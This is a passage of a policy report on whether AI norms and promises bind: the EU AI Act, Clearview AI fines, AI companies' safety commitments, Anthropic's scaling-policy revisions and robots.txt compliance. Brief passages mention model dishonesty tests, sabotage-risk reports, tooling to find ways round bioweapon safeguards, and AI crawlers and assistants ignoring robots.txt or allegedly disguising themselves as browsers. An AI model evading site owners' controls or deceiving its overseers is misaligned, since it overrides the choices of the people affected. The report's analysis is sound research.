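The EU's AI Act turned part of the same norm into law. Since February 2025 it has banned social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools (except for medical or safety reasons), and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet. It also bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent an imminent attack, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Even for these purposes, national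 law must permit its use, and a court or independent authority must approve each use in advance unless the case is urgent.

The Act has large gaps. It does not cover national security, so it would not apply to a European agency that did what the NSA did. It treats facial recognition on recorded footage as high-risk but does not ban it, so the police may be able to avoid the ban on live facial recognition by waiting until they have a recording.

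Hungary soon tested that boundary. In March 2025 its parliament, in which Viktor Orbán's party had a large majority, passed a law that let the police ban Pride marches on the grounds that they harm children. The law also extended facial recognition to minor offences, including attending a banned march, which carried a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Attending a march is not one of the serious crimes on the Act's list, so live recognition would clearly have been illegal. But the Hungarian police send still images to a state institute, which compares them with official photographs.

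Civil liberties groups argued that this still counted as live recognition. The Act's definition includes identification after a short delay, to prevent this kind of evasion. Whether Hungary broke the Act therefore depended on how quickly the institute identified people, which outsiders could not see.

The police banned the Budapest march of 28 June 2025 and put up cameras along the route. Well over 100,000 people came, making it the largest in the city's history, and the police later announced that they would not penalize participants. The size of the crowd explains that decision better than the AI Act does, because fining even a tenth of the marchers would have meant more than 10,000 cases. The European Commission had said it was examining the law but took no action before the march.

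The Act relies mainly on national authorities to enforce its bans. In a case like this one, a Hungarian authority would have to act against the Hungarian police, and each country decides whether and how far its public bodies can be fined. The Commission can sue a government, but that usually takes years. Companies have been liable for fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover since August 2025, but many governments missed that month's deadline for naming the authorities that would impose them. By early 2026 no authority had announced a fine under the bans. However, a year is a short time for enforcement, and some companies may have quietly dropped forbidden products.

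### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, copies photographs of faces from websites and social media and sells searches of them, mostly to the police. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other pictures of that person, with links to where they appeared. The New York Times exposed the company in January 2020, when Clearview had about 3 billion images.

European regulators used binding law against Clearview. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022 for breaking EU data protection law. France added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had ignored its order, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Regulators have apparently collected none of these fines, which total nearly €96 million. By 2025 Clearview was advertising a database of more than 50 billion images.

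Clearview says that EU law does not apply to it because it has no offices or customers in the EU. Regulators therefore have no bank account to seize or licence to withdraw, and an American court is unlikely to collect a European regulator's fine. In the first section's decision rule, the penalty (F) was large, but the chance of having to pay it (q) was close to zero. The AI Act's ban on copying faces from the internet has the same weakness. The Dutch regulator has considered holding Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, who might then risk arrest if they travelled to Europe.

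Clearview has had to make concessions in the United States. An Illinois law lets people sue companies for collecting their facial data without consent. To settle one such case in 2022, Clearview agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies nationwide. In 2025 a judge approved another settlement that promised the people in its database a stake in the company worth about $52 million. American government agencies can still buy from Clearview, and the immigration service signed a contract worth up to $3.75 million in September 2025.

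European regulators have also enforced the law against Clearview customers within their jurisdiction. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used Clearview without permission. It ordered the police to train their staff and, where secrecy rules allowed, to notify the people whose pictures they had uploaded.

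## What AI developers did after making promises

In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their most powerful models before release, protect them from theft and report their limitations. Nine more companies later made the same promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including nine that had already made the White House promises, promised to publish policies on severe risks. No authority could punish a company for breaking these promises. Researchers have checked how well the companies kept them, but had to rely mostly on what the companies chose to publish.

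### Scores for the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. One was whether a company brought in outsiders for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. For each of the 16 companies, the researchers looked for evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024, and they gave a point only if they found enough. Two of them separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole team then settled the rest.

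The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. Companies did best on watermarking (92 percent), which helps people recognize AI-made images and audio, and much worse on red-teaming (35 percent). They did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief could copy to run the model. The average for this commitment is 17 percent in the paper's summary but 23 percent in its detailed table, because Palantir has a score of zero in the summary and full marks in the table.

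These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report to the public, and a company that protects its model weights well has good reason not to reveal its methods to potential thieves. The scores can also make a company look better than it should. Several companies got full marks for watermarking because they made no images or audio that needed a watermark. The eight companies that did make such content averaged 84 percent. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta, for instance, got a point for working with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

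The scores also cannot show what the promises caused, since the researchers did not score the companies as they were before July 2023 or compare them with companies that never signed. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but they would have done that anyway to sell them. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, four months before it made any promises to the White House. Such conduct counts as compliance, but not as constraint in the sense defined in the first section.

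The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments. Von Stein raised the same objection about the IMF treaty.

Practices that began after the promises are more likely to have resulted from them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored points for sharing information with the government, because they agreed in August 2024 to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. But the government did not announce the institute until November 2023, so the companies could not have made such an agreement before then, whether or not they had promised to share information.

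### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they set a deadline. Each company promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) lists nearly every published version of these frameworks with its date. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, names the signatories that had published no framework by late 2025.

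| What the company published | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| A framework before the Paris summit | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| A framework or draft while the summit was meeting | Cohere, xAI (draft) |
| Something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

xAI's draft said that a revised version would follow within three months, but the company took six. Four more companies joined the commitments after Seoul. Of these, Magic and Nvidia have published frameworks, while 01.AI and MiniMax had not done so by late 2025. That made twelve of twenty signatories, or 60 percent. None of the three Chinese signatories was among the twelve, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out.

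The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged developers on more than publication and found that ten of the original sixteen had not fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave six of them an F and gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-.

The dates of the twelve frameworks are better evidence that the promise had an effect than their number is. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before the Seoul summit, and Naver and Magic followed that summer. The other seven appeared between 3 and 17 February 2025. The companies' legal liability and their customers' wishes did not change in those two weeks, and the EU's rules for the most capable models would not apply until August. The promise best explains the timing, because it came with a date and was made to governments. But it may only have led some companies to publish earlier what they would have published later that year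 to satisfy the EU.

The number then stopped growing. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) counted twelve in May 2025, and Zhu found the same number in September 2026. Safety frameworks had easily passed Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third mark among the signatories, but the remaining companies did not adopt them. After the summit, those companies faced no further deadline and little pressure beyond a bad grade from a watchdog.

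### What the frameworks promise

A company could meet the deadline with a framework that committed it to very little. The Seoul text also required companies to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which frameworks contained such provisions. Only six had capability thresholds as well as conditions for halting both development and deployment: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By this stricter standard, 30 percent of the twenty signatories complied, rather than 60 percent.

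Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used 65 criteria to compare the frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the difficulty of the task does not fully explain the low scores.

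Much of the problem is vague wording. Companies say they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", and Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept its commitments. A vague framework may have few recorded violations because almost nothing would count as one.

Companies can also change their promises. Zhu traced commitments through twelve revisions of seven companies' frameworks and found 306 significant changes to existing commitments. Of these, 230 (75 percent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments.

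Under xAI's December 2025 framework, a model was acceptable if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. In the next version, in June 2026, xAI replaced this rule with a general promise to judge whether each risk was acceptable. Anyone who ran the test could have caught xAI breaking the old rule, but it is hard to imagine a result that would clearly break the new one.

Companies were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. When they published an account of a revision, they failed to clearly identify 70 percent of the weakenings, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. Zhu considers this pattern consistent with Brunsson's organized hypocrisy but does not infer that anyone meant to hide the changes. Zhu was the only person who coded the data. The remaining checks came from versions of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of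 the companies in the study. These models agreed well on the direction of each change but less well on whether the company had announced it.

### What companies had done by mid-2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers testing as well as policies. The institute is an American non-profit that called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. No company earned more than a C+ overall. For risk assessment, which covers the testing that companies carry out, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai (the new name of Zhipu AI) failed.

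Mistral and Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, while Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not. Their grades show no visible difference in testing between signers and non-signers. The grades are expert opinions based largely on public documents, and four companies are too few to support a general conclusion, but the comparison shows that outsiders may learn little about a company's testing from whether it signed.

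The leading companies test their models before releasing them to the public. But OpenAI told the institute that outsiders had finished testing its model only after OpenAI's own staff had been using it widely for some time. That breaks a promise to test before deployment if internal use counts as deployment, but not if the promise covers only public releases. Internal use can be risky if the model can write code or act on the company's systems.

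The experts also found that almost no company obtained an independent review of its tests. Anthropic and Meta reported that they had put most of their frameworks into practice, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AI companies define safety, judge whether they have achieved it and interpret the results themselves. An outside reviewer with access to internal records could check the companies' reports, and Anthropic and G42 have promised to commission such reviews.

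According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. The most demanding promise has therefore weakened fastest, while routine testing has continued.

### Whether Anthropic's policy changed what it built

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards once a model reached certain capability levels. Anthropic first activated these safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company could not rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, though it had not shown this.

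The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate programs that check users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous content, and tighter security around the model's weights. An early research version of the classifiers added about 24 percent to the computing needed to run the model, though Anthropic later reduced that overhead.

In a post announcing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the policy had given it an incentive to develop these safeguards and that it had been able to put them in place "at reasonable costs". It also said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first version.

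Anthropic had a reason to emphasize the policy's successes, because in the same post it explained why it was loosening the policy, including by dropping its pledge to pause. But it also admitted that, although it had hoped clear thresholds would help persuade others of the risks, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed one. That admission makes the post more credible, though it is still a company's account of its own motives.

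Anthropic might have built the safeguards without the policy:

- **Liability.** If a model helped somebody carry out an attack, the victims might sue its developer. Anthropic would have had this worry whatever its policy said.
- **Customers.** Businesses want reliable models, but few of them gain from a filter for questions about weapons, and researchers may find that it blocks legitimate work in biology. Customers are therefore a weak explanation for these particular safeguards.
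- **Expected regulation.** The EU's rules were due to apply three months later, so Anthropic had reason to prepare for them. But the EU could not fine developers of such models until August 2026, and its rules did not prescribe these classifiers.
- **Conviction.** Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over concerns about safety. The people who wrote the policy might have wanted the safeguards anyway.

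xAI offers a rough comparison. It released Grok 4 in July 2025, when it faced much the same liability and the same approaching EU rules, but had only a draft framework. It published a safety report on the model about six weeks after the release. Liability and expected regulation were evidently not enough to make every developer publish its safety work at launch. But xAI and Anthropic also differ in their leaders' attitudes to risk, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from Anthropic's promise.

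The policy probably mattered most when the evidence was unclear, because it required Anthropic to act as if a model had crossed a threshold unless tests showed otherwise. Without that rule, managers with a launch date to meet could have argued for releasing the model without the safeguards until somebody proved it was dangerous.

Eight days before the launch, Anthropic also revised the policy so that its security standard no longer required protection against theft of the weights by certain employees with privileged access to its systems, which made the standard easier to meet. The revision also suggests that Anthropic took the text seriously, since a company that didn't would have had no reason to edit it just before a launch.

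Anthropic's claim about its rivals is weaker. OpenAI published its first framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed after eight. But METR had introduced the idea earlier in 2023, and that autumn the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park. The three companies may have responded to the same pressure. In July 2025 OpenAI also activated stronger biological safeguards, for its ChatGPT agent. It may have copied Anthropic, or its models may have reached similar capabilities at about the same time. OpenAI said it was applying its own framework. If true, this is evidence that OpenAI's promise also had an effect.

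The burden of the May 2025 safeguards (c in the first section's decision rule) was modest. Anthropic's experience therefore suggests that a promise can lead a company to accept a bearable burden somewhat earlier or more reliably than it otherwise would. It is weak evidence of what a company would do if keeping its promise meant falling behind its rivals, and Anthropic itself warned that stricter safeguards might be impossible to adopt alone.

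### Robots.txt, where researchers can count the violations

Researchers have little to measure with only a dozen companies and a few model releases a year. But web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines and AI developers, make millions of requests a day. Many websites have a file called robots.txt that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. The Dutch software engineer Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994, and the body that sets internet standards formally adopted it in 2022. A crawler that ignores the file still receives the page, but the website records the visit, so its owner can see the violation.

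Researchers can also observe what crawlers do without the norm by changing the file and checking whether the same crawlers behave differently. This is almost impossible with treaties or safety frameworks. A Duke University group led by Emily Wenger ran such a test in 2025, following 130 crawlers that identified themselves on the university's websites for 40 days. The instructions in the file ranged from slowing down to staying away altogether. The stricter the instruction, the less likely crawlers were to follow it. Some kinds of crawler, including those that gather pages for AI search, rarely checked the file.

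Downs and colleagues would expect this pattern, since a crawler's operator loses little by slowing down and much more by collecting nothing. A researcher who tested only the mildest request would conclude that the norm was working well.

Also in 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego and the University of Chicago reached a more favourable conclusion about large AI companies. Most of those companies' crawlers obeyed the file when collecting training data, though ByteDance's was a clear exception. Most AI assistants that fetched a page because a user had asked about it did not obey. The two studies are compatible and suggest that compliance depends on a crawler's purpose.

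Both studies probably overstate compliance, because crawlers that pretend to be ordinary browsers are hard to recognize. In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers this way to get around bans. Perplexity denied it and argued that an assistant fetching a page for a user is not a crawler. That is an application dispute, since Perplexity did not claim that crawlers may ignore the file. In December 2025 OpenAI changed its documentation to say that the file's rules may not apply when a ChatGPT user requests a page. As a result, some requests that would once have looked like violations are no longer covered by the rules OpenAI says it accepts.

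Commercial figures look worse but need careful interpretation. TollBit, which helps websites charge AI companies for access, reported that the share of AI crawlers' requests that ignored robots.txt, the file in which website owners list pages that are off limits to crawlers, rose from 3.3 percent in late 2024 to 13.3 percent in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit benefits if website owners are worried. The share can also rise because owners put more pages off limits, even if crawlers behave as before. A crawler that never reads the file and requests 1,000 pages at random would commit about 30 violations if 3 percent of pages were off limits and about 130 if 13 percent were.

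Many website owners added bans, and some stopped relying on requests. In July 2025 Cloudflare began to block AI crawlers on new customers' websites unless the owner chose to let them in. Other owners installed Anubis, a free program that makes a visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before it can load a page. Each puzzle takes only a moment, but the work adds up for a crawler that loads millions of pages. With these barriers, owners protect their own sites rather than rely on someone else to enforce their bans. The barriers can also shut out harmless crawlers, such as those that archive the web, and people with old browsers.

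Not everyone can protect a website this way. In the San Diego and Chicago study, about 60 percent of 203 professional artists had never heard of robots.txt, and many used hosting services that did not let them edit it. Sites that can block AI crawlers may lose human visitors by doing so. In a working paper from the end of 2025, Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman estimated that large news publishers that used robots.txt to ban AI crawlers lost about 23 percent of their traffic and about 14 percent of their human visitors. If that estimate is right, it is also indirect evidence that some crawlers obeyed the bans, because traffic should not have changed if every crawler had ignored them.

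American judges have given robots.txt files little legal force on their own. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI broke a copyright law against getting around technical protections when it ignored the publisher's robots.txt file. In December 2025 Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, dismissed that claim and compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn. By that reasoning, a website owner who blocks crawlers with technical barriers may gain a stronger legal claim as well as better protection. The ruling did not decide whether copying the articles was lawful.

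A robots.txt file can matter more in Europe, because EU copyright law lets anyone with lawful access copy works for data mining unless the owner has objected, and for online works the objection must be machine-readable. Owners still have to word the file carefully. In 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled against the Dutch publisher DPG Media partly because its file banned certain AI crawlers by name but not the one run by the company it was suing. The copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI developers, published in July 2025, includes a promise to follow robots.txt. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, but xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign.

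## How professed norms can excuse defection

An actor loses less by breaking a norm if it has a respectable excuse. In the first section's example, an actor complied because it expected to lose 11.5 by breaking the norm and only 10 by complying. If an excuse cuts the damage to its reputation (r) from 15 to 9, its expected loss from breaking the norm falls to 9.7, and it breaks the norm.

A professed norm can supply the excuse in at least four ways:

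- A promise takes the place of a law that would have bound the promiser.
- A promise earns trust that the promiser's conduct does not deserve.
- A promise includes a condition that releases the promiser if rivals do less.
- One actor's retreat from a promise becomes a precedent for others.

### Declarations in place of law

The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, compares declarations on AI to money. Just as each note buys less when a central bank prints money while output stays the same, each declaration does less to change behaviour when governments keep issuing them without any means of enforcement. The first declaration on a subject may matter a good deal because it records a consensus and sets an agenda, and the second may reinforce the first. By the tenth or twentieth, if no binding rule has followed, a new declaration mainly shows that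 governments are stuck.

Floridi calls this the crying wolf effect, although the declarations warn of real dangers, unlike the shepherd boy's false alarms in Aesop's fable. Because nothing happens to those who ignore the declarations, companies and officials learn to ignore the next warning too. People tire of summits that are all supposed to be historic, and their distrust spreads from one institution to others. The companies' incentives stay the same. Signing has no downside and refusing looks bad, so nearly everyone signs, but few change their behavior much.

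Floridi does not object to soft law, meaning rules that bind nobody legally, as such. He calls it iterative when it leads by stages to binding law, as earlier privacy principles led to the EU's data protection regulation. He calls it substitutive when declarations replace enforcement. To tell which kind a draft is, he would look for four things:

- a sunset clause or a date for review;
- a statement that the text prepares a binding agreement, with a timeline;
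- specific duties for identifiable actors;
- some monitoring or reporting, however slight.

He thinks a text with none of these is almost certainly a substitute for binding agreements, though one with all four may still achieve nothing if politicians lose interest. He says evidence that successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely would refute him.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

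Since 2023 governments have issued a declaration at each of a series of AI summits.

| Declaration | Date | Endorsed by |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul (ministers) | May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU |
| Paris | February 2025 | About 60 countries |
| New Delhi | February 2026 | 88 countries and international organizations |

Floridi judges all four, as well as UNESCO's recommendation, to be substitutive. He makes a partial exception for the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, because the OECD already had a peer review system and European legislators drew on its principles.

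The Paris summit supports Floridi's argument. In Seoul, ministers had said they would work on shared thresholds for severe risks in time for Paris, but the Paris statement contained none and dealt mainly with making AI inclusive and sustainable. The United States and Britain refused to sign it, which suggests that refusing was less awkward than Floridi assumes. The New Delhi declaration attracted the most support and, by his account, assigned no duties and required no reports.

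Floridi's verdict on Seoul is less convincing, because the governments' statement was not the only text agreed there. Companies also promised to publish safety frameworks. That promise named the companies and set a deadline, and anyone could check whether they had published. It therefore meets at least one of his four tests, arguably two, and seven companies published a framework within two weeks of the deadline. Anthropic says that the principles behind such frameworks have since helped to inform laws in California and New York and an EU code of practice. Because these are not international agreements and owe more to company policies than to the summit declarations, they count more against general pessimism about voluntary promises than against Floridi's claim about summits.

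He may also be judging too early. The OECD published non-binding privacy guidelines in 1980, and the EU adopted its first binding data protection directive 15 years later, in 1995. Only 27 months passed between the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations. The sequence also does not show that declarations kept governments from legislating, since governments that had lost interest in regulating AI would also issue vague declarations and pass no laws.

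A more direct test of the idea is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026 and President Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the one-page accord made self-regulation the official response to an alarming run of safety failures. It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers only vaguely to future laws. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start".

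The accord names its signatories and provides for outside checks, so it does better on Floridi's tests than the summit declarations do. But it would have displaced a law only if a law had otherwise been likely. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. An administration with that preference might have passed no law anyway, and then the accord only made its inaction look better. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, which would make the accord a step towards law.

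### Trust that conduct does not deserve

Declarations can also reassure people who have no protection, which Floridi calls the governance illusion. The public sees summits and expert panels and reasonably assumes that somebody is in charge, so it presses less for regulation. Campaigners know that nobody is, but they use up their time drafting principles, and officials can answer their demands by pointing to the work in progress. This resembles the paradox of empty promises in human rights.

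His examples do not show this very well. He cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used an unlawful calculation to demand money from welfare recipients, and SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. He says that both countries had formally adopted principles of AI ethics. But Robodebt was fully under way by 2016 and the Dutch rules for SyRI date from 2014, while both governments endorsed the OECD's AI principles only in 2019. The principles did not exist when the systems began, so they cannot be why the public accepted the systems at the outset. A Dutch court ended SyRI in 2020, ruling that it breached the European Convention on Human Rights.

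A better example is Anthropic's promise to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. The company's policy contained an exception, but many people thought the promise was binding. Williams and Freund, who write for the AI policy research organization GovAI, say in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

A company benefits from appearing responsible. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and that many joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He does not mention the promise to pause, so nobody can say how many people it attracted. But a company can benefit in this way for years before anything tests whether it will keep its word.

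### Anthropic's pledge and its exceptions

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, contained only a narrow exception to the pledge. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in October 2024, made the exception much broader. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

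Google DeepMind and OpenAI added similar conditions in 2025. The table compares these clauses with the third version of Anthropic's policy.

| Framework | What changes the company's duties | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A reckless actor creates an extreme emergency | Consult government authorities and present its case publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival reaches a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Make the case to the US government for regulation |
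| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Others in the field do not adopt similar protocols | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Confirm this, announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising overall risk and stay safer than the rival |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all relevant rivals have strong safeguards | Meet a stricter standard, and delay if necessary |

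OpenAI's clause is the hardest to abuse because the company has to announce that it is using the clause. Google DeepMind's is the loosest, since it says only that the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on what others do.

A condition of this kind is not necessarily an excuse, because in the first section's tariff model the threat of retaliation sustains the agreement. But the threat works only if it worries the party that might defect. A developer that cares little about safety will not mind if its rivals become less careful too, and may even welcome it.

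If every leading developer may do less on safety whenever one rival does, the least careful company can lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the rival slows this decline but does not prevent it. If the proper safeguards rate 10 on some scale and the weakest developer's rate 3, a company with OpenAI's clause could drop to 4 and still keep its promise, provided it judged that overall risk would not rise much.

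### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic argued that the overall danger depends on every developer. If it paused while others carried on, it said, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

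The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to keep the protections against chemical and biological weapons that it introduced in 2025. But security strong enough to prevent state-backed theft of a model is now only a recommendation to the industry. An appendix lists how Anthropic will respond to its competitors. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a model able to speed up AI research dramatically, it will delay its own such model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will match them or delay. If one competitor finds a better safeguard that is no more expensive, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily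 delay.

The old policy also let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if rivals did not have them, but it started from strong ones. As Williams and Freund point out, the important change is that Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and adopts stronger ones if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

An invented example shows how much the starting point matters when a company knows little about its rivals. Suppose Anthropic has four rivals, each with an 80 percent chance of having strong safeguards, and can find out the truth about each of them only half the time. Suppose also that these chances are independent, and that under the old policy it would weaken its safeguards whenever it had clear evidence that at least one rival fell short. For each rival, the chance of such evidence is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so Anthropic would keep strong safeguards with a probability of

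0.9⁴ ≈ 66 percent

Under the new policy, if it has no clear lead, it has to match its rivals only when it has clear evidence that all four have strong safeguards. For each rival, the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the probability is

0.4⁴ ≈ 3 percent

The rivals behave the same way in both cases. Anthropic could still choose strong safeguards when nothing requires them, but the promise would contribute much less to that choice. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these scenarios applies.

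Version 3 also began requiring Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models and explaining why it went ahead with them. If a decision relies heavily on the argument that rivals create much the same risk anyway, the report must examine that argument. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must then approve it. Anthropic can still use its rivals as an excuse, but these rules make that harder to hide.

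### Broken promise or honest revision

Critics who regarded the pledge as unconditional say that Anthropic broke its word. In this report's terms, Anthropic revised a norm rather than broke one, because it announced the change and there is no evidence that it had already passed a point at which the old policy required a pause. That may not comfort people who relied on the pledge, since a promise to stop in dangerous circumstances gives little assurance if the company can withdraw it as those circumstances approach.

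The timing gives the critics some support. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk that its models might pursue goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one. However, Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

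In its defence, Anthropic says it faced requirements it probably could not meet alone. It cites the research institute RAND, which had judged that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic also says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to accept it. They see three options. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, falling behind its rivals. It could have kept the pledge and later used the exception, which would have tempted it to claim that it added little to the risk. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why, which they prefer. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have meant expensive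 safeguards or a pause.

They also concede that the pledge raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards, and that an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release will not cause the same outcry. They were less worried than others because they had never thought a pause likely. But even a small chance of a pause may be worth keeping if the danger is large enough, and Anthropic could have published Risk Reports without giving up the pledge. The main argument for dropping the pledge is therefore that it could mislead people.

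Anthropic's later conduct gives some grounds for trust. It published another *Risk Report* (2026) in August, as promised. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, almost three months ahead of target. Building this system was one of the new policy's public goals, which Anthropic calls non-binding.

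Anthropic has revised the policy four more times without restoring the pledge. In April it added that it could still pause when the policy did not require a pause, and later that month it let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, to make its models safer. The same version guarantees fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, whereas version 3.0 had promised them to all staff with regular clearance. Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic.

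### Whether other developers followed

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding any transparency. Many had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so its opinion that a promise was unrealistic would influence them. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy a leading company's good practices because recruits and customers ask for them. If a leader can raise standards this way, weakening its own practices may also make it easier for rivals to weaken theirs.

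Four months after Anthropic released version 3 of its policy, xAI dropped its numerical limit on how often a model could be dishonest in a test. That fits the fear that one developer's retreat will prompt others, but there is no evidence that xAI was following Anthropic, and xAI had always promised less. The Future of Life Institute found that three other developers had also retreated from pledges to pause. However, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already added conditions about rivals' behavior in 2025, before version 3, so it cannot have prompted those changes.

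If Anthropic set a precedent for those conditions, it did so with the broader exception of October 2024, since Google DeepMind added its clause four months later and OpenAI added its own two months after that. The timing suggests that they may have copied Anthropic, though each company had its own reasons for wanting a way out. If they did copy the exception, the damaging precedent was a little-noticed clause in a policy that still promised a pause, rather than the open revision that critics attacked.

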